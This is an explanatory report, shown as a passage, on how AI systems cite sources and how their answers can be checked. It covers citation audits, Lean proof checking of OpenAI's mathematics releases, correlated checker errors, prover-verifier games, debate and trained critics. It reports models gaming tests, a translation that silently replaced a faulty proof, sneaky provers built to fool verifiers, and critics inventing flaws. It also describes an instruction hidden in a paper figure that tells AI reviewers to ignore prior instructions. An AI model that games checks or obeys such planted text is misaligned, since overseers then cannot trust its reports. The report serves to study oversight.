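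Most products now retrieve pages before the model writes. A program numbers the pages or excerpts, and the model puts one of those numbers after each sentence. This can go wrong at any step. The search may miss the best page, or the excerpt may leave out a qualification further down. The model may also write a sentence from what it learned in training and then add the number of whichever page looks closest.

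A system can instead copy passages word for word as it writes and build the answer around them. Software can guarantee that the words match the source, but an exact quotation can still mislead. For example, a sentence quoted from a court judgment may be summarising the losing side's argument rather than stating the court's view.

The third method is to write the answer first and search for a source afterwards. The source then has no influence on the answer, and a search for text that resembles a false statement may well find a page that repeats it. Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards and found a trade-off between coverage and correctness (cited in Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026, *Cited but Not Verified*).

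Research agents search many pages and write long reports with citations, passing information through several stages. One model may summarise pages, another turn the summaries into notes, and a third write the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, because both the content and the citations can change along the way.

### What can be wrong with a citation

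A citation may point to a source that does not exist, like the invented court decision. The source may exist but not support the statement, like the real decision in which the tenant lost. It may support the statement even though the model based its answer on something else. It may also match the answer exactly and be wrong.

Researchers mostly measure support, using two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the statement they accompany. Among the statements that need a source, citation recall is the share that are supported by their citations. Suppose the shop owner's answer contains five statements that need a source. The first has two citations that support it, the second has one that supports it, the third has one that doesn't, and the last two have no citations. Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%. Two of the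 five statements are supported, so recall is 40%.

When citation precision is low, the user opens pages that don't help her, and when recall is low, she has to search for sources herself for much of the answer. A system can achieve 100% precision by citing a source for only one safe sentence, so neither number is informative without the other. An answer can also score perfectly on both and still be false if its sources are false.

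### The first systems and audits

In *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI described an early system of this kind. They trained a version of GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser, collect quotations and write an answer that cited them. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. These figures measure preference, not whether the quotations supported the answers. Nakano and colleagues warned that a capable model could pick sources that people find convincing even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence.

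*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind model that gave an exact quotation with each answer. In two test sets, raters judged its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for longer explanations. These shares rose to 90% and 80% when the model declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure about. Menick and colleagues stressed that a supported claim can still be untrue.

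Commercial products did less well at first. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people examine answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Systems whose answers seemed more useful tended to have less precise citations, which could mislead users who judge by appearance, though four systems are a small sample.

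Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) used an automatic method called SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements lacked support. A single unsupported sentence can make a long answer fail, so the figure for statements is a better guide to how often a reader who opens one link will find that it doesn't support the claim.

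For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge roughly 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. Many answers with bad sourcing may therefore have been correct, but a careful reader would still have had to spend time finding proper sources.

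*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search products and research agents on 303 questions and found large differences between them as of August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode had a citation precision of 79%, compared with 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. YouChat's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but never cited two-thirds of them in the text. Such a long list looks thorough but doesn't help the reader choose which page to open. A language model judged whether sources supported statements, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators, so small differences between products mean little.

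### Links that work and claims that fail

The audits of 2026 cover newer systems and separate invented sources from real ones that don't support the claim. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems, most of which have since been replaced. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had never saved a copy. By this test, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. A real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would also count as invented, though Rao and colleagues consider their estimates conservative.

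Research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which had the highest rate of all. OpenAI's research agent invented only 3.5%, so the problem seems to lie in how a particular product works rather than in long research itself. Four other OpenAI models produced about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them, which suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of copying them from search results.

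Software can easily detect dead links, but checking whether a page supports a claim takes much more work. Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models on 130 research questions and tested whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 48% of its citations led to a page that supported the claim.

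More searching made this worse for the two models on which they tested it:

| Tool calls allowed, such as searches | Citations that support the claim, GPT-5.4 | Citations that support the claim, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Part of the fall may come from the method, which checks a sentence against each cited page separately. A sentence that combines facts from two pages can therefore fail both checks, and longer research probably produces more such sentences. The method also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may be for only the last one. The researchers calibrated a language model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand,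 then used it to make the final judgments.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar pattern in biomedical research. The agents invented about 35 of 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, but 15.9% of the real citations were to papers that didn't support the claim. Checking only that the cited paper exists would therefore catch about 5% of the bad citations.

The shop owner's $5 search for a decision's name was worthwhile because it caught half of all errors. If models rarely invent decisions and the search catches only 5% of errors, it prevents an average loss of $2.50 with the 97.5% model, which is less than it costs, so she should skip it. She can find the remaining errors only by reading the decisions, so a direct link to the right paragraph becomes more valuable as invented sources become rarer.

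### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A reader can open every link, find that each page supports its sentence, and still be misled. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies conclusions that are stronger than the cited documents together justify. In the shop owner's case, a report might conclude that landlords must pay for leaks from upstairs and link to five judgments in which they had to. If three of those judgments depended on a clause that her lease lacks, opening any one link won't reveal the problem.

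For each conclusion in a report, one automated search looked through the cited documents for support and another looked for qualifications and contrary evidence. A language model then rated how far the conclusion overstated the evidence on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant a material overstatement. On the largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 51% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because when two people rated a sample of 73 conclusions, one of them agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. The differences between systems are probably too large for inflated scores to explain entirely.

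Singha Roy and colleagues also examined whether models opened the pages they cited, which users normally can't see. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it relied on excerpts from the search results, typically about 585 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly requested the full text of only 2% of the pages it cited.

When the researchers gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less. The models could apparently draw more careful conclusions, but only when they could see the qualifications and were told to report them.

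### Citations that get lost

Some well-founded statements lose their citations before they reach the reader. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three open-source research agents, using 20 research questions. In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 85% of the errors in final reports arose in the model that coordinates the work and writes the report. Roughly 31% of that model's errors were statements that its material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on a note that had none.

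Stages that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In AI-Q, the stage that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. Hirsch and colleagues then told the coordinating model to avoid uncited information and gave it excerpts from the sources instead of another model's notes. These changes raised citation recall by only about five percentage points.

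An agent asked to revise a report may also drop its citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), research agents revised their own reports. After one agent, Sonar Deep Research, reflected on its drafts, 68% of the reports it produced contained no citations. A user who asks for a shorter or clearer version should check whether the sources are still there, or keep the first draft.

### Citations the answer did not rest on

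A correct citation may not show how the model reached its answer. A model can state a fact it learned in training, then cite any retrieved page that seems to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. To test for it, researchers added a statement from the model's answer to a page the model had considered relevant but had not cited. The model then cited the altered page in 57% of cases.

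In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with smaller models and a smaller change. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. Citations switched in this way for 9% to 15% of statements in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages.

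They found much the same in three models that had been trained further with rewards for correct answers. The experiment might not have detected a change of less than about seven percentage points, but it makes a large improvement unlikely, as one would expect when the reward ignores citations.

The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a page. It doesn't directly show what the model based its original answer on, and the altered page did contain part of the statement. Khan and Bhuyan also tested only small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

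If the shop owner only wants to know whether a judgment supports her claim, she may not care whether the model used it. But she would be wrong to treat the citation as evidence that the model had weighed the case law. A system that looks only for support can find a citation even for a careless answer. If one court in ten has sided with tenants like her, a search for a favourable judgment will find that court's ruling.

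### Sources that are themselves poor

A source can fully support an answer and still be unreliable, like the April Fool's story about microscopic bees in *New sources of inaccuracy*. A more common concern is that a language model may have written the source. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited 2,848 answers about politics, health and the environment from four AI search products. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), which summarises that audit, a detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated.

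Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate, so the figure doesn't measure how many sources were bad. A bigger problem is that readers normally treat a second page as independent evidence. If a model invents a decision, someone publishes it in an AI-written blog post, and another model cites the post, the shop owner will find two sources that agree because one copied the other. She can avoid this by tracing the decision to the court's own database, but then she is back to a more laborious check.

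### Who opens the links

Few readers open citations, so most get little use from the links. *User First Intelligence* cites a 2025 study by Chapekis and Lieb, in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that showed one. Most of those searches probably concerned small matters that weren't worth checking, so the figure doesn't show that people skip checks they ought to make.

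Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, studied how citations affect trust among people who mostly don't check them. They invited 303 people to ask ten questions each on a website and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the site then added no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some groups got relevant pages from a Google search for the answer, and others got pages that the site had found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and people could see the page's address only by moving the mouse over it.

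People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five did. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%, and a check meant only hovering over a citation to see its address. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Either the addresses disappointed them or they checked because they already had doubts, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

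According to the paper's summary, even random citations increased trust, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of citations in general. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, and the only direct comparison with uncited answers includes only answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers were rated 7.55 on average, against 7.73 for answers without citations, which is not a significant difference. However, readers who didn't check the citations couldn't tell random ones from relevant ones, so any trust they gained from seeing a citation can't have depended on its quality.

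*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a large randomised experiment with Americans, provides more direct evidence. Links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links or citations were wrong or invented. The same effect stops the shop owner from making her $10 check. Neither experiment shows that the effect is as large as the jump from 97.5% to 99.8% in her example, because a rating on a scale doesn't translate into a probability.

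### When silence counts against the seller

Economists have reason to expect sellers to behave better when they can prove their claims. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who can stay silent about quality but can't fake proof of it. Hila's verifiable disclosure, which includes citations, looks like the same kind of proof.

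Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth, and proof is free. If nobody offers proof, buyers pay 50, so every seller above 50 gains by proving their quality. Buyers then expect unproven goods to be worth 25, so sellers above 25 prove their quality too. This continues until only the very worst sellers, who have nothing to gain from proof, stay silent, and buyers can safely assume the worst of anyone who offers none. This reverses Akerlof's market, with the good sellers leaving the silent group instead of the market.

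If proof costs the seller 5, the process stops at a quality of 10. A seller at that level can pay 5 for proof and receive 10, or stay silent and receive 5, the average quality of the silent group, so both choices leave the seller with 5. If proof cost less, fewer sellers would stay silent.

Applied to language models, the argument implies that a reader should be suspicious of a missing citation. A system that has found a supporting judgment can link to it with almost no effort, so an answer without a link probably means that it found none. But a system can also cite sources that don't support its answer. A citation therefore isn't proof until somebody opens the page, since a bad citation looks the same as a good one.

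The provider's incentive to cite accurately therefore depends heavily on how many readers check. Suppose an unsupported citation gains the provider one unit of goodwill from each reader who doesn't open it and loses it *v* units from each reader who does. If 10% of readers open it, the provider gains overall when *v* is below 9, and if 1% do, when *v* is below 99. Readers who never open a link benefit from those who do, because the provider can't tell in advance who will look. But readers have little reason to check citations for strangers, and a reader who finds a bad one usually tells no one.

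Even accurate citations show only what the system selected. In the economists' model, buyers know that quality is a single number and that the seller could have disclosed it, so they notice when it is missing. The shop owner doesn't know how many judgments went against tenants like her, so she can't tell if the answer leaves them out. She could ask for the strongest decision on the landlord's side, with the relevant paragraph. If the system can't supply one, there may be none, or it may have searched badly. If it does, she will learn more from reading that decision than from a sixth judgment in her favour.

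## Automatic checkers and training for checkable answers

The shop owner could have software do the reading for her. A program can look up the decision in a court's database, compare the judgment with the answer, or have a second model evaluate the answer, often for a few cents. The table lists the main kinds of checker, starting with those for which a pass is the strongest evidence that the answer is correct.

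| Checker | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | Accepted or rejected | Whether the statement means what people intended | Translating the mathematics into a formal language |
| Program tests | A program, some inputs and the right outputs | Passes and failures | Faults on inputs nobody tried | Writing good tests |
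| Comparison with sources | One claim and a source text | Supported or not | False or one-sided sources | A search and a model run for every claim |
| Repeated answers | One question, asked several times | How far the answers agree | Errors the model makes every time | A full answer for every repeat |
| Second model | The question and the answer | A verdict or a score | Errors that both models make | One more model run |

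### Proofs and program tests

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the accepted rules. The result doesn't depend on whether the author was careful, honest or human, so an accepted proof removes the problem of hidden action.

The reader still has to understand the statement. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so "*n* − *m* is never negative" is a theorem about natural numbers, though most people would call it false. The reader must also check that the proof adds no assumptions and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

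Tests prove less about a program, because they cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Suppose a program works out when a lease's notice period ends and goes wrong only if the notice is dated 29 February. If it passes on 300 random dates, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of dates. But 300 random dates have only about a 19% chance of including a 29 February, while a tester who thinks of leap years can find the bug with one test. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) gave a popular programming benchmark 80 times as many tests, and models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Some models also game the tests, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

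### What Lean settled in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written, in 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result, and report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

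OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, and revised 14 others. A sign error had broken the argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. OpenAI had written in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that such research proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

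Errors can spread because the manuscripts build on each other. One contains a claimed proof that no program can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof relies on two other unconfirmed results from the release. If each of those independently had a 90% chance of being right, the proof would have at most an 81% chance of being correct.

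For the results with Lean proofs, people have much less to check. A 199-page manuscript on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has a nine-line formal statement that an expert can read in a few minutes. The statement uses the definition of the function from Lean's main library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a trick. But when they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements across the collection matched the original problems.

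Lean also can't measure whether a theorem is worth having. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

### A checked proof that differs from the written one

Developers often have a model translate a written proof into Lean. If Lean accepts the translation, the theorem is true as formally stated, but the written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1.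 When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

The model had done what the usual procedure rewards. In that procedure, a model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. No step compares the accepted proof with the written one, so replacing a bad argument with a good one counts as success.

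Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced the proof in September 2026 with a long paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean version differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

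These differences don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two separate proofs, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The differences still matter to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma, because the cited Lean result doesn't cover the four-derivative version.

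Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can always solve. This result concerns the hardest possible cases, so it is little help in estimating how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. The two mismatches they cite from an actual release are more useful evidence, though two examples aren't enough to establish a rate.

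A mismatch in the main statement is more serious. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and called this part of another famous prize problem. The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole release, but anyone can check this objection by comparing the proof with the official description. If he is right, OpenAI described the result misleadingly even if every step in the Lean code is valid.

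### Comparing claims with sources

Nobody can put the shop owner's question into Lean, but a program can split the answer into separate claims and compare each with a source. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, SAFE, in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE has a language model list the individual facts in a long answer, search Google for each one, and decide whether the results support it. Its verdicts matched those of hired human annotators 72% of the time. When the researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the annotators.

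Those figures compare SAFE with hurried people, not with experts. Splitting an answer into separate claims can also lose the link between them. Suppose the answer reads "The tenant won because the landlord had ignored earlier leaks." A program might split this into "The tenant won" and "The landlord had ignored earlier leaks." The court's judgment could support both claims even though the tenant won because of a clause in the lease. The program would then miss the error in "because", which would mislead the shop owner if her landlord has ignored earlier leaks but her lease has no such clause.

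Comparing an answer with a source is still a good way to catch the citation failures that automated audits have found. It works best with a source chosen for its reliability, such as the court's own database.

### Asking again, or asking another model

When no source is at hand, a program can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning and calculate

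*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose the program asks ten times for a decision in the shop owner's favour. If the model names ten different decisions, *H* is about 2.3. If it names one decision seven times and three others once each, *H* is about 0.94. If it names the same decision every time, *H* is 0.

High entropy is a good reason to doubt an answer. Low entropy is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. GPT-5 still got 14% of the questions wrong when Kalai and colleagues tested a similar safeguard.

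A second model can judge answers on nearly any subject, but someone may need to check its verdict too. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". That verdict is weak evidence, because most claims to have solved a famous problem are wrong, and a model could learn to dismiss them all and usually be right.

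The writer of a text can also try to influence the language model judging it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph, telling any language model to ignore its previous instructions and review the paper favourably. Nick Brown, who investigates errors in published research, found the instruction, and the publisher retracted the paper. The same trick wouldn't work in a Lean proof, because the kernel that checks the proof doesn't follow instructions written in English.

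### Two models are not two witnesses

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Suppose a company tests a checker on 800 errors by many different models, and it catches 640, or 80%. The checker shares the misconceptions behind 100 of these errors, for instance because it learned from the same web pages as the models that made them. It catches only 10 of those 100, but 630 of the other 700.

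The shop owner uses this checker on answers from a model with the same training. Half of the model's errors now come from misconceptions that the checker shares. Out of 100 errors, the checker catches 5 of the 50 that come from shared misconceptions and 45 of the other 50. Its catch rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, although the checker hasn't changed.

Adding a second checker with the same training as the first doesn't help much. If two checkers each caught 80% of errors independently, only 4 errors in 100 would get past both. But if half the errors are ones the checkers share, and each checker catches 10% of those and 90% of the rest, about 41 in 100 get past both.

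If the shop owner uses the 90% model with one such checker and drops her own $50 check because she believes the 80% figure, her expected cost rises from about $70 to $100. This assumes she would catch the remaining errors as often as other errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer or with the same basic design. It was also larger for more accurate models, so models may not become better checks on each other as they improve. However, some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose the same one for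 a sensible reason.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The vote counted all 15 models equally, so weak models outvoting a strong one may explain part of the shortfall.

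Even a large panel of models can agree on a wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on one question they all chose the same wrong option. The answer key may be wrong on some questions like this, in which case the models were right. This is another reason to check answers against something outside the models.

Different developers' names are therefore only a rough sign of independence.

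### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can judge

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed one way to do this in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*.

The game uses grade-school maths problems with known answers. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. It earns a high reward for convincing a much weaker model, the verifier, with a correct solution in the helpful role or an incorrect one in the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on solutions of both kinds, and the prover trains again against the improved verifier.

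The sneaky role prevents the problem that Wen and colleagues found with human raters, whose approval rose without an increase in correctness. If the verifier rewards a superficial feature, such as a confident final line, sneaky solutions will exploit it, and the next round of training will stop the verifier from rewarding it. Helpful solutions must then earn high scores in ways that wrong solutions can't easily copy.

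Over several rounds of training, people with little time to judge the solutions became more accurate on the helpful ones and less accurate on the sneaky ones. The clarity that helped a small model therefore also helped people, even though the prover wasn't trained on their judgments. By contrast, OpenAI reported that when a model was trained only for correct answers, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they did judging less optimised ones.

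The helpful prover, which was trained to give checkable answers, gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Suppose the model trained for correctness is right 80% of the time and a user catches half of its errors, while the checkable model is right 70% of the time and she catches 80% of its errors. She would act on a wrong answer in 6% of cases with the checkable model, compared with 10% with the other, but she would also get fewer right answers. Which model she should prefer depends on the stakes, as with abstention.

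The game also needs problems with known answers, such as grade-school maths problems, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. Most questions about leases don't have known answers, and this experiment gives little idea of how well the training would work on them.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that it would be harder to tell a lie than to refute one. In their first experiment, a simple program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two opponents, one of them arguing for the right digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

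Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Only the debaters could read the story they argued about, but a program marked which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

In both experiments, the debaters had evidence that the judge couldn't see in full, and they couldn't fake it. Debate helps less without those advantages. Earlier, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard questions about long passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat having a single model argue for an answer assigned at random. But compared with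 letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and the results were mixed on tasks such as maths and logic.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a model 400 Elo points stronger. (In chess, a player with that advantage scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores.) The overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but at most 13.5% of the time in three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. Even the rate in debate is too low for important decisions.

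A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that its honest opponent knows there must be a mistake but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater should win without finding the exact mistake. The mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about the argument, so the rules still need testing on real disputes.

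The shop owner's question suits debate fairly well. One model could argue that a decision helps her and another that it doesn't, each quoting the judgment, and software could confirm the quotations. If the decision depended on a clause that her lease lacks, the second model would have a strong incentive to quote that clause. But two models with the same training might both overlook it, and then the debate wouldn't alert her to the problem.

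### Training critics

A critic is a model that points out flaws in an answer, which is often more useful than a bare verdict. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and people who read its comments found about 50% more flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this to code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, and the researchers trained a critic on these known flaws. Raters preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs.

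Critics also invent flaws. Suppose a critic flags 30 of every 100 answers from the 90% model, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. If the shop owner makes her $50 check on only those 30, her expected cost is $87 per answer, barely below the $90 cost of checking everything. If the critic's comments also point her to the doubtful sentence, so that a check costs $10 and finds 95% of the errors among the flagged answers, her expected cost falls to $51. Most of the saving comes from the comments, because the critic still misses two of the ten errors.

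A developer who rewards a critic only for the right verdict may get a critic that makes up its reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a way to prevent this. DeepSeek trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and to match human experts' scores for it. The verifier could match those scores while inventing the problems, so DeepSeek added a meta-verifier, a second checker that tests whether the listed problems are real. The rated quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier supplied the quality ratings, they don't account for mistakes that both checkers share.

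DeepSeek then used the verifier to reward a model that writes proofs. With extra computing time for repeated checking, that model scored 118 out of 120 on problems from the 2024 Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. This is good evidence that a trained checker can improve proofs in ordinary prose, though it comes from competition problems, where experts agree on what counts as a valid proof.

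### Who chose the checker

A checker also does work that its user can't fully see, so it is an agent in the economist's sense. If the provider chooses the checker, its strictness will depend on the provider's costs. Suppose that flagging a right answer loses the provider $1 in goodwill, because the warning annoys the customer, while letting a wrong answer through loses it $4 on average, because few customers ever notice. The provider then does best if the checker flags only answers with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. But the shop owner's $50 check pays for itself when that chance is above about 3.1%. Even a checker that knew each answer's exact chance of being wrong would therefore leave unflagged the answers between 3.1% and 20%, which she ought to check.

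If a developer trains a judge on human ratings, the judge may learn to approve the same kinds of persuasive errors that the raters approved. If the developer then trains the writer to satisfy that judge, the writer's remaining errors will tend to be the ones the judge misses.

OpenAI's mathematics releases raised similar questions about people. The company published ten results in August 2026, each with a formal proof, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness. However, it described its October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some might contain errors, which left more of the checking to outside mathematicians.

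Accounts also differ on who caught the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its internal audit found the problems. The difference matters to outsiders deciding how far to trust the company's own review. OpenAI also consulted an advisory group on how to publish the results. It calls the group independent, but Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI formed it. Such a group can still give honest advice, but its independence is harder for outsiders to judge.

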